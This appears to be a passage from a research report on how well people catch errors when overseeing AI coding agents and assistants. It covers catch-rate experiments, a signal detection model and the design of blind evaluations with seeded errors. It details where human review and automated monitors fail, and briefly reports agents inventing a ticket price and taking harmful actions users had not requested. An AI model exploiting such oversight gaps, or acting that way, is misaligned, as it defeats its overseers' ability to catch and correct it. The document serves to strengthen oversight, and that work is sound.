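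Six months of work may also improve her reviewing, because she will know the codebase better and may recognise faults she would have overlooked in her first week. A test given in that first week would not reveal this improvement either. But experience does not reliably protect against missed errors. The radiologists in the screening study had 5 to 30 years of experience and still missed more cancers at work than in the laboratory.

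## Do these effects appear when people oversee AI models and agents?

People who oversee AI miss a large share of its errors, often while feeling sure of their judgement. Some evidence suggests that they catch fewer when nothing has alerted them to possible errors. In experiments published in 2026, average catch rates ranged from 14%, for a single dangerous command that reviewers had not been warned about, to about 65%, for wrong answers that researchers had asked them to look for. The experiments also differed in other ways, so warnings alone can't explain the gap, and none followed reviewers through months of routine work.

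### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment, in which 36 programmers used a coding agent to write six short functions. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a fault that made the automated checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that passed every check. For example, a function that added up members' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

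Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They submitted each function once it passed the checks and they were satisfied with it. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, then did three more.

Participants readily identified the visible failures but repaired only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), with 10 of 36 repaired in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They usually didn't realize they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

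Most of the misses came from people who had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks. Often the extra checking was too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence of the defect. In five cases a participant had this evidence on the screen but did not realise what it meant, and in four cases a participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

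If we count everyone who noticed the defect, the catch rate rises to 32 of 71, or 45%. This is the fairer figure for someone like the robotics engineer, who can send a faulty change back without repairing it herself.

The improvement between rounds is what a first-failure effect would produce. Participants did extra checks about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91% of cases), but in the second round they more often recognised the defect when they had produced evidence of it (19 of 20 cases, compared with 11 of 15 in the first). After failing a task that had seemed to go well, one participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions". The repair rate was still higher in the second round when the researchers allowed for differences between the tasks.

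Surprise is not the only possible reason, because by the second round participants had also practised with the agent and learned from the feedback which solutions had failed. The first round is not a clean measure of a first failure either. Task order varied, so about half of the participants had already seen a visible failure before their first silent defect.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, and 1 of 11 that came after an intervening correct task. This could mean that one success is enough to make people less careful again.

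The researchers themselves call that conclusion suggestive, and the evidence for it is thin. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and even if they had come from 11 different people, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 2% and 38%. Overall, participants repaired 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. If people's alertness had simply worn off, detection should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. Six people who happened to be poor at finding defects would explain the result just as well.

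### Is the catch rate too high or too low?

Several features of the experiment probably made the catch rate higher than it would be in ordinary work:

- The researchers told participants at the start that the checks covered only basic functionality, which gave them a reason to look further.
- Two thirds of the tasks contained a defect, so participants soon had grounds for suspicion.
- After each task, participants rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, which reminded them that checking mattered.
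- The feedback between rounds probably raised the second-round rate further.
- Each task was a single short function with a full list of requirements. An engineer may have to judge a change against a large codebase and requirements that nobody wrote down.

Other features of the study probably lowered the result. Missing a defect did no harm, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes. Few participants were experts. The seven who described themselves as advanced programmers repaired 57% of silent defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. The choice of defects could have moved the result in either direction. Nine of 12 people found the billing error, but only one of 12 noticed that the code wrongly merged classes held back to back.

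We can't tell which of these influences is larger. For a reviewer who has had no warning, the first-round rate of 28% is a better starting point than the overall 39%, because it excludes the effect of feedback. With 36 participants, the true first-round rate could plausibly be between 16% and 44%.

Programmers may do even worse with problems their instructions do not mention. *Looks Fine to Me* gave participants every requirement the code could violate. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which the AI's code had security flaws that nobody had asked about. Only two participants caught any. One saw at once that the code would let any user edit another user's profile, and the other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns.

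### One dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much closer test of an unexpected first failure. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent, which asked them to approve its commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

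Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this catch rate covers only first failures. The sample is large enough to place the true rate for people in this situation between about 12% and 16%. But the testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk, which probably made them less careful. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, because it used the result to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check.

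The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that a run of harmless requests makes people less watchful. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it did not, the later group may have contained more people who clicked through requests quickly.

Even when the command came early in a session, 83% of testers approved it. A long run of good work during the session cannot explain those misses, although the testers may have picked up the habit of approving requests in earlier work. If a company only shortened its reviewers' shifts, most of this problem would remain.

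### What approval logs can and cannot show

In everyday use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to the same article. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a figure of 93% and attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's February risk report relies on the same kind of observation when it remarks that users are not very cautious.

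A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99.9% of requests. To measure the share of dangerous requests that reviewers catch, a company would have to know which requests were dangerous.

In the logs, users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they do not approve everything out of habit. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this rate is not evidence that they are good at finding errors. The logs also show that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Reviewing requests catches no errors in those sessions, even if an experiment found a high catch rate among people who read them.

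Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something seriously harmful that the user had not explicitly asked for. So harmful actions get past people in real work, but the logs do not show how many others those people stopped.

People without a software background did considerably better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In one condition, 34 people approved or refused each of an assistant's 18 actions during a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The participants blocked 60% of these and allowed 94% of the actions that the task required. They took an average of about eight seconds for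 each decision.

The consent form mentioned only collaboration with an AI assistant, but the participants had reason to be suspicious. Before they began, they answered questions about which kinds of action an assistant should take without asking, and more than a third of the actions then went too far. However, some of the approvals that Yan counts as failures may have been sensible. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Without that action, the share blocked rises to 68%.

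Yan's results are also slight evidence against a simple prevalence effect. In another condition, a model approved eight harmless actions by itself, so seven of the ten requests that reached participants went too far. If only rarity mattered, participants should have caught more of these than when they decided on every action, but they approved 46% of them, compared with 40%. However, errors were far more common in both conditions than in ordinary work, and participants may have trusted the model to have dealt with the real dangers.

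### Reviewers who know that they are looking for errors

Some experiments remove surprise altogether by asking people outright whether the AI's work is correct. People still miss about half of the errors.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result meets some condition. Each programmer judged ten AI-written assertions, half of them wrong, in 45 to 60 minutes. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

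These programmers rejected 26% of the correct assertions, so rejecting assertions at random at the same rate would have caught 26% of the wrong ones. Reading the code raised the share caught by only 23 percentage points. The main problem was therefore low sensitivity, not a strict criterion, since the programmers had good reason to expect errors.

One of the paper's examples shows why this is hard. A function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer than some limit. The AI's assertion skips pairs with equal values, when it should only avoid comparing an item with itself, so it fails when the same number appears twice. The assertion is short and looks like what an experienced programmer would write.

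*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found similar catch rates among people reviewing the work of an agent that searches the web and reports an answer. The paper reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, the agent made up a youth price for an aquarium ticket in six cases when it could not find one, and participants noticed in three of them.

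In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge finished answers, two thirds of which were wrong. They caught 39%, 52% or 65% of the wrong answers, depending on the summary. The tasks also differed between summaries, so the type of summary may not explain all of the difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

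In the third study, half of the answers were wrong. The results imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary display and 13 of 24 with an improved one. They rejected only two of the 48 correct answers, so they were much better than the programmers at telling good work from bad. But they had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web to do the task themselves. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

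### Clinicians who read with AI

Wrong advice from AI misleads even doctors, who have more training than the participants in most of these experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

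When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82% to 46%. Experience reduced this drop but did not eliminate it. A wrong rating does not always mean a missed cancer.

The ten correct suggestions gave the system a good record, as months of sound changes do for a coding agent. But every group of radiologists saw those ten first, so we can't tell how much the record contributed. People may also follow advice simply because they see it before forming their own view. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice, because the advice led them away from answers they would otherwise have got right.

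### How the experiments compare

| Study and task | Warning | Exposure | How common errors were | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: approving commands | Knew of an evaluation but not its purpose | One session | One dangerous command per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues: silent defects in code | Knew that the checks were incomplete | Six tasks | Silent defects in two tasks, visible ones in two more | 28% before feedback, 51% after |
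| Yan: approving each of an assistant's actions | Knew only that the study concerned work with an AI assistant | 18 actions in about 11 minutes | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Kaufman and colleagues: judging assertions | Asked whether each was correct | 10 items in 45–60 minutes | Half | 49% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study: checking answers | Asked whether each was correct | Nine tasks in an hour | Two thirds | 39–65% |
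| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study: checking answers | Asked whether each was correct | Eight tasks in an hour | Half | 54% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: rating mammograms | Believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product | 50 mammograms | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | 20–46% |

The experiment with the rarest errors and the least warning had the lowest catch rate, as the older research would predict. But the table cannot show that rarity or surprise caused it, because the tasks also differed. Some testers glanced at a command, while some programmers studied an assertion for five minutes. None of these studies gave the same errors to warned and unwarned reviewers, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of a warning.

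All of these experiments also had far higher error rates than the robotics company's one dangerous fault in 5,000 changes, and none lasted long enough for a reviewer to gain months of experience with a reliable agent. For now, any claim about the engineer's sixth month has to be based on research about older automation.

### Does the older research carry over?

There are good reasons to doubt that these effects appear when people oversee AI models and agents. Code reviewers usually work at their own pace with the code in view, unlike Mackworth's participants. They can also run tests, and they know far more about the work than a student knows about a simulated engine.

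Each of these advantages is real but limited. Self-pacing helps only if people use the time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants could take longer over a task but often stopped once the evidence looked good enough. Tests helped many of them, since 26 of the 28 defect repairs came from checks aimed at a specific risk. But people can also stop looking for errors once tests pass. One participant saw the examples and the required check pass and "assumed the solution was correct". Programmers and radiologists with more expertise caught more errors, but even the most experienced groups missed about half of them.

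Studies of medical records and messages offer better evidence that experts do not simply approve what a machine writes. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports on 919 replies from 100 clinicians. The clinicians started from the AI's draft in 58% of cases, and fewer than half of those replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. *For the record*, a review of automatic note-taking, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

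That reduction is much larger than anything in the table. It shows that people can review machine output well under favourable conditions. The drafts had so many errors that no reviewer could come to expect a clean one, and a wrong word in a transcript is often easy to see. According to the review, omissions may be harder to catch, because the reader has to notice what is absent. Many dangerous faults in code are omissions, such as a missing speed limit for when a person is near the robot arm. The clinicians' heavy rewriting is weaker evidence, since people also rewrite drafts to suit their own style.

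The older findings may apply to overseeing AI because the job is similar. People still have to supervise a system that usually works, and their attention is still limited. In a seminar talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg said that many "new" problems of overseeing AI "are not so new at all".

Many users of AI agents also have competing tasks, which made people worse at noticing failures in Parasuraman and Molloy's flight simulations. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users must pursue their own goals while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's first study said they wanted to do other work while the agent ran. A dedicated reviewer has fewer competing tasks.

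Rarity also seems to matter in work that resembles AI review. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes experiments with people who label data for AI systems. They missed fewer targets as targets became more common, and in one experiment they missed over half when 10% of the items were targets. Combining several people's answers reduced misses in most conditions, but not in the one where people missed over half, because a majority vote increases misses when most people miss the target.

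AI may be harder to oversee than older automation in two respects. The first is the amount of work to review. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents generate plans, actions and results faster than people can meaningfully review them. Their position paper reports no experiment, but the times in *Looks Fine to Me* illustrate the problem. People who repaired a silent defect spent almost 11 minutes on one short function, including the time to prompt the agent and make the repair. The robotics engineer has an average of 12 minutes for an entire change, which may contain many functions.

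The other is that the errors look plausible. An engine gauge outside its normal range is easy to recognise once someone looks at it, but a wrong assertion can look just like a correct one. The cause of an error may also be far from where the reviewer is looking. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically appeared about a fifth of the way through, long before the visible failure. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents seldom acted on it. A person would have had to read the whole record, not only the final answer, to have a chance of noticing this evidence.

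How much of the older research applies therefore depends on the form of oversight. Approving an agent's commands one by one closely resembles the old monitoring tasks, because the requests come quickly, nearly all are harmless, and the user wants to get on with something else. The decline over an hour's watch and the delays of a second or two matter much less for careful code review. The effects of expectation are more likely to carry over, because they depend on what a person believes about the system rather than how fast the work arrives.

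Even so, surprise can't fully explain missed AI errors, because programmers who knew that some assertions were wrong still missed half of the wrong ones. If the robotics engineer cannot recognise a subtle fault when she is looking for one, reminding her to expect faults will not be enough.

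## How far can a forewarned test misstate the risk?

A forewarned test can make the number of missed errors look several times smaller than it is, even if reviewers are as able at work as they were in the test. Nobody has measured this misstatement for people who review AI, so the figures here come from a model. The model calculates how many errors one imaginary reviewer, whose ability never changes, catches as errors become rarer.

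The model is ordinary signal detection theory. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it for studying how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as a signal detection task, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) models the checking of AI-assisted work the same way.

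### One reviewer at three error rates

Suppose we score how suspicious each change seems to the reviewer. Sound changes score 0 on average and faulty ones score 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Her sensitivity, d', is the difference between the two averages. A d' of 3 is high. If half of all changes were faulty, she could catch 93% of the faulty ones while wrongly sending back only 7% of the sound ones. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions in Kaufman and colleagues' study had a d' of roughly 0.6, based on their average results.

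The reviewer sends back every change that scores above some point k, which is her criterion. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the general rule for the best place to put it. For a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and to whom a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the steps are:

1. Let p be the share of changes that contain an error. If she lowers k slightly, she catches a few more errors, in proportion to p × φ(k − d'), where φ is the height of the normal curve. She also sends back a few more sound changes, in proportion to (1 − p) × φ(k).
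2. Her mistakes are fewest where this gain and this loss are equal, which is where φ(k − d') / φ(k) = (1 − p)/p.
3. The left side equals e raised to the power d'k − d'²/2. Taking logarithms and solving for k gives k = d'/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d'.
4. Faulty changes score d' on average, so the share of them that score above k is Φ(d' − k). Here Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point.

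Putting the value of k into the last step gives:

catch rate = Φ(d'/2 − ln((1 − p)/p)/d')

When 30% of changes are faulty, ln(0.7/0.3)/3 is 0.28, so the catch rate is Φ(1.5 − 0.28), or about 89%. The catch rate falls to Φ(−0.03), or 49%, when 1% of changes are faulty, and to Φ(−0.80), or 21%, when 0.1% are.

The reviewer is as able as before. She still sends back every change that is more likely to be faulty than sound, but when errors are rare, fewer of the faulty changes meet that standard.

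If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, (1 − p)/(10p) replaces (1 − p)/p in the formula. The reviewer then sends a change back whenever the chance of an error exceeds 1 in 11.

| Share of changes with an error | Catch rate, equal costs | Sound changes sent back | Catch rate, miss ten times as costly | Sound changes sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | 3.7% | 98% | 16% |
| 1% | 49% | 0.12% | 77% | 1.2% |
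| 0.1% | 21% | 0.007% | 49% | 0.12% |

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that the detection rate depends on the criterion as well as on sensitivity. A weaker reviewer, with a d' of 2, could therefore also catch 89% of the errors in the test if she sent back 22% of the sound changes. If she weighed misses against false alarms the same way at work, where one change in 1,000 has an error, she would catch fewer than 4% of the errors.

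### From the catch rate to a year of missed errors

Suppose a company's reviewers check 1,000 changes every day of the year, and one change each day contains a serious error. In the company's forewarned test, 30% of the changes were faulty and reviewers caught 89% of them. The company multiplies 365 errors by a miss rate of 11% and writes in its safety case that about 41 serious errors a year will get past review. If the reviewers adjust to the real error rate as they do in the model, they will miss about 288, seven times as many.

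When reviewers treat a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the test would lead the company to expect 9 missed errors, but it would get 188. Reviewers who care more about misses let fewer errors through, but the test now understates the number by a factor of 22 because they miss almost no errors during the test.

An error in robot code is far more than ten times as bad as a needless query about a sound change, which gives reviewers a reason to query more changes. But to go on catching 89% of errors at work, they would have to treat a miss as about 430 times as bad as a false alarm. They would send back about 37 sound changes a day, when only one change a day contains an error. That may well be worthwhile for the company, but an individual reviewer sees it differently, because she deals with the trouble of a false alarm the same afternoon and may never hear about an error she missed.

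### Where real reviewers depart from the model

People usually shift their criterion less than the model does. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) had 319 people judge which of two squares contained more dots. When a cue stated that one side was three times as likely to be correct, the typical participant's criterion moved 70–79% of the optimal distance. When a correct answer on one side earned three times as many points, it moved only 28–41% of that distance.

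The weaker response to points suggests that stressing the harm a miss would cause may do less to keep reviewers alert than a company hopes. However, the stakes were small, and judging dots is very different from reading code.

Searches for rare targets show a similar shortfall. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the average hit rate fell from 58% when half of the displays contained targets to 40% when a tenth did. The hit and false alarm rates together imply that the criterion moved a little over half as far as the model predicts. Based on the pattern that Caruso and colleagues found, the real shift may also level off below an error rate of about 1%, whereas the model's criterion keeps getting stricter as errors become rarer.

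Other influences would make the real catch rate lower than the model's. Reviewers would miss more errors when their attention lapses. A reviewer may also look less carefully when she expects to find nothing, and the model leaves this out because it holds her sensitivity fixed.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) treats effort as an economic choice. In its example, checking every line of a financial statement takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so a full check saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong. An AI reviewer given these figures did check more as the stated error rate rose, though not in the way the theory predicted. It caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. The experiment involved no people, but they have the same incentive to skimp.

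The table applies each of these changes to the company with 365 errors a year. A miss and a false alarm count as equally bad in every row except the second.

| Assumption | Missed errors a year expected from the test | Missed errors a year at work |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 41 | 288 |
| A miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm | 9 | 188 |
| The criterion shifts three quarters as far | 36 | 215 |
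| The criterion shifts half as far | 32 | 133 |
| The criterion stops shifting once errors fall to 1% | 41 | 187 |
| Attention lapses on 7% of changes at work | 41 | 293 |
| Sensitivity falls to 2.5 at work | 41 | 341 |

In these variants, the reviewers miss between 4 and 22 times as many errors as the test suggests. The true factor could be smaller, since the share of cancers that radiologists missed in the breast-screening study was only two and a half times as large at work as in the laboratory. The company cannot use the model to correct its test result, because changing one uncertain assumption, how far the criterion shifts, moves the predicted catch rate at work from 21% to 64%. It can better use the model to check whether the safety case would still hold if the catch rate were as low as the model predicts.

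### How many reviewers a test needs

Even a test with realistic conditions can mislead if too few people take part. Suppose each reviewer meets one unexpected error and all of them catch it. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of this result with n reviewers would be 0.95^n, which first falls below 5% when n is 59. A company therefore needs 59 reviewers, all successful, to claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%.

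A test needs 299 clean trials to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same number for tests that look for harmful model outputs. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) extends the calculation to a miss rate of 0.1%, which takes 2,995 clean trials. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean trials needed is three divided by the miss rate.

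If there is a single miss, the company would need 93 reviewers rather than 59 to support a miss rate below 5%, and 473 to support one below 1%. It should expect some misses even from good reviewers. If the true miss rate were 2%, all 59 reviewers would succeed only 30% of the time.

Most existing studies are too small to support claims of this kind. If all 36 programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues had repaired their first silent defect, the result would have supported only the claim that the miss rate is below 8%. Supporting the 99.975% detection target worked out earlier for the fictional RobotCorp would take about 12,000 independent attempts without a miss. Companies won't find that many reviewers who have never seen the agent fail, so they would have to support such a target mainly with evidence about their automated checks.

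A company cannot reach 59 by showing each person many errors. If three reviewers each catch 20 seeded errors, the test records 60 successes, but only three of those involve a first failure. Catching all three is compatible with a first-failure miss rate as high as 63%.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on testing an automated evaluator, found no false signals in 20 independent components, which puts an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-signal rate. Dividing the same data into 54 smaller units would have lowered the limit to 5.4%, but the paper treats that figure as descriptive and bases its conclusion on the 20 components.

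### Why more participants cannot cure bias

These sample sizes deal with sampling error, which is the chance variation in who takes part and which errors they encounter. A larger test reduces sampling error but not bias, which is a difference between the test and the actual work that pushes every result in the same direction.

In the basic model, a forewarned test with 100 reviewers who each judge one faulty change would give a catch rate of 89%, plus or minus about 6 percentage points. With 10,000 reviewers, the margin would shrink to 0.6 points. The catch rate at work would still be 21%, so the larger test would only make the company more confident in an estimate that is far too high.

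A test of 30 unwarned reviewers, with errors at the real rate and one error per reviewer, would be far less precise. Between two and eleven of them (7% to 37%) would normally catch their error. But a company that planned for any figure in that range would be much better prepared than one that planned for 89%.

Large surveys have gone wrong in this way. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of how many adults in India had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. The larger survey, which typically had about 25,000 respondents, differed from official records by 37% on average, while the smaller, with about 2,700, differed by 14%. The larger survey also had narrower margins of error.

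Kaur makes a similar distinction for safety tests of AI models. A test needs enough trials, but it must also resemble the inputs the system will receive in use, and success must reflect something more general than having learned to pass the test. The 59 reviewers meet only the first requirement. If they all saw the same fault, their success in finding it would be weak evidence about whether reviewers would find a different one, even if nobody had warned them.

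### Why a second reviewer may add little

In the basic model, having two people read each change, as RobotCorp does for changes that affect safety, would still let most errors through. Each reviewer misses 79% of errors at work, so both would miss 62%, or 227 a year in the example, even if their misses were unrelated. With the 11% miss rate from the forewarned test, the same calculation gives only 1.2%, or about five errors a year.

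Two reviewers' misses are probably related, because both reviewers see the same agent's record and hear the same news about it. Suppose that half of all errors occur in months after an incident, when both reviewers are suspicious and each misses 10% of errors, and half occur in quiet months, when neither expects anything and each misses 90%. Each reviewer misses 50% over the year, so multiplying their miss rates suggests that 25% of errors will get past both. In fact, both miss 1% of errors (10% × 10%) in the months after an incident and 81% (90% × 90%) in quiet months, which averages to 41%. Nearly all of these errors get through in quiet months, when the second reviewer is no more alert than the first.

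The same arithmetic applies when some faults are harder to see than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed it for separately written programs that fail on the same inputs. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) extended it to the search for faults in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They proved that if someone applies one fault-finding method twice, multiplying the miss rates always understates the chance that both attempts miss a fault, unless every fault is equally hard to find. The gap equals the variance of the miss rate across faults.

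They illustrated this with students who checked railway signalling code containing 16 seeded faults. On average, a student missed 42.6% of the faults. Multiplying that rate by itself suggests that two students together would miss 18.1%, but allowing for differences between the faults raises the estimate to 24.4%.

An experiment by Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, seems to contradict this. Participants searched simulated mammograms for a rare letter, and those in pairs could not see what their partner had marked. The pairs found 70.9% of the targets, more than the 64.9% expected from two independent searchers based on the results of people working alone.

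However, the members of pairs had each found somewhat more than the people who worked alone, possibly by chance. If their misses were independent, multiplying their individual miss rates would predict a detection rate of 73% for the pairs, slightly above what they achieved. The experiment is good evidence that a second independent look helps, but not that a pair can do better than two independent searchers. The pairs also lacked the months of shared experience that might have taught both members to expect to find nothing.

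A second check is also less useful when the second person can see the first person's work. In another experiment by Cymek, the second searchers could see the first searchers' marks and spent significantly less time on each image. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone. In two earlier aviation studies that Cymek reviews, pairs who watched an autopilot together detected no more of its failures than one person did.

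If a company does not know how its reviewers' misses are related, it can still calculate limits on how often two reviewers will both miss an error. Srivastava recommends Fréchet bounds, which give the lowest and highest possible chance that two events happen together. When each reviewer misses 79% of errors, between 58% and 79% of errors get past both. The company cannot rule out the upper limit, at which the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed.

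## How should an oversight evaluation be designed so that its result holds in deployment?

A catch rate is likely to hold in deployment if reviewers met the test errors as they would meet real ones: in their ordinary work, without a specific warning, and after a long run of changes without errors. A company can come closest to this by covertly placing a few seeded errors in live work, with a safeguard that stops them from taking effect. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) found no published test of this kind for the people who check AI agents inside the leading companies. Apollo Research, where Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues work, has planted failures in agents' work to measure what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors miss. But Anthropic writes that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the human review that follows, and OpenAI lists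 reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

### Making the test resemble the work

Reviewers should know that they will be tested, but not when or on which changes. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015), a crime laboratory in Texas, announced such a programme for its toxicology section. Test samples arrive by the same route as real evidence, and staff do not know which is which. Until then, analysts in nearly every forensic laboratory in the country had known when they were being tested. Forensic Resources' *The Blind Leading the Blind* argues that such open tests cannot give trustworthy accuracy rates, because people behave differently when they know they are being watched. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that several national organisations have recommended blind tests for this reason. Knowing that tests happen may still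 make reviewers a little more careful, but this does not distort the result if the company keeps the programme running in deployment, because reviewers will have the same knowledge there.

Reviewers should see about as much good work before the first seeded error as they would on the job. A company that cannot wait that long can test different people after two weeks, two months and six months. If the catch rate is still falling at six months, the company has no basis for a claim about the rate at twelve months. The company should leave the agent's ordinary small mistakes in place, because they give reviewers a reason to keep checking, and a test without them would be harder than the real work.

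Each reviewer should get only one serious seeded error, because catching it changes how they look for the next. Different reviewers should get different errors, because the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues varied so much in difficulty that a test with only one of them could have produced almost any result. It is best to model seeded errors on mistakes the agent has made. Some should also be spread across several changes, each harmless on its own. Barrett and colleagues plan to test RobotCorp's automated analysis with faults split over two to five changes, and human reviewers need the same test if the safety case relies on them to catch such faults.

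Reviewers should have the same workload and pay in the evaluation as in deployment. An engineer who earns a bonus for each fault found will search harder than one on a salary, while a volunteer with nothing at stake may search less. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, write that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, which leaves it disconnected from practice. In a realistic test for the robotics company, reviewers would check 40 changes a day with the usual deadlines and interruptions.

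If reviewers normally read the agent's explanation of a change, a seeded change also needs an explanation, written in the agent's style and as reassuring as the agent would make it. At RobotCorp, reviewers do not see the explanation at first, but Barrett and colleagues recognise that the agent can still steer their attention through the description attached to each change. The agent may also have written some of the tests that the change passes. A trial that removes all of this text measures a form of review that the company doesn't use.

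The company also has to define what counts as a catch. A reviewer who sends back a faulty change because she dislikes a variable name has not caught the fault, so a rejection should count only if it identifies the fault. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) applied this rule to AI reviewers, which judged 65 code changes with planted defects and 69 without. In a comparison of eight models, 295 of 308 rejections named the planted defect, so counting every rejection would have added 13 false catches. Including sound changes was just as useful, because it showed that the models that detected the most defects also rejected the most sound code.

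Reviewers' activity is a poor measure of whether they catch errors, and a company that judged attention by clicks and keystrokes might rate its best reviewers as the least attentive. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who repaired a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it.

For live monitoring, the definition of a catch needs a time limit. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Whether this counts as a catch depends on how much harm the agent could have done in that time.

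The result also depends on where a company plants the errors. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers, because automated monitors select what people see. They propose planting errors across all agent activity and counting how many the monitors and reviewers together miss. If the monitors send half of the planted errors to reviewers, who catch 90% of those, the whole system catches 45%, whereas a test that gave the errors directly to reviewers would show a catch rate of 90%.

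### Four designs compared

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Forewarned laboratory test | Whether people can recognise certain errors when they look for them, and which errors are hardest | How often they catch errors they do not expect |
| Laboratory test with one unannounced failure and a cover story | How people respond to a first failure, and what causes them to miss it | The effect of months of routine work |
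| Seeded errors placed covertly in live work | The catch rate of the real staff in real conditions, for the kinds of error planted | The catch rate for kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Retrospective search for errors that reviewers passed | Which real errors got through, and roughly how many | Errors that the searchers also miss |

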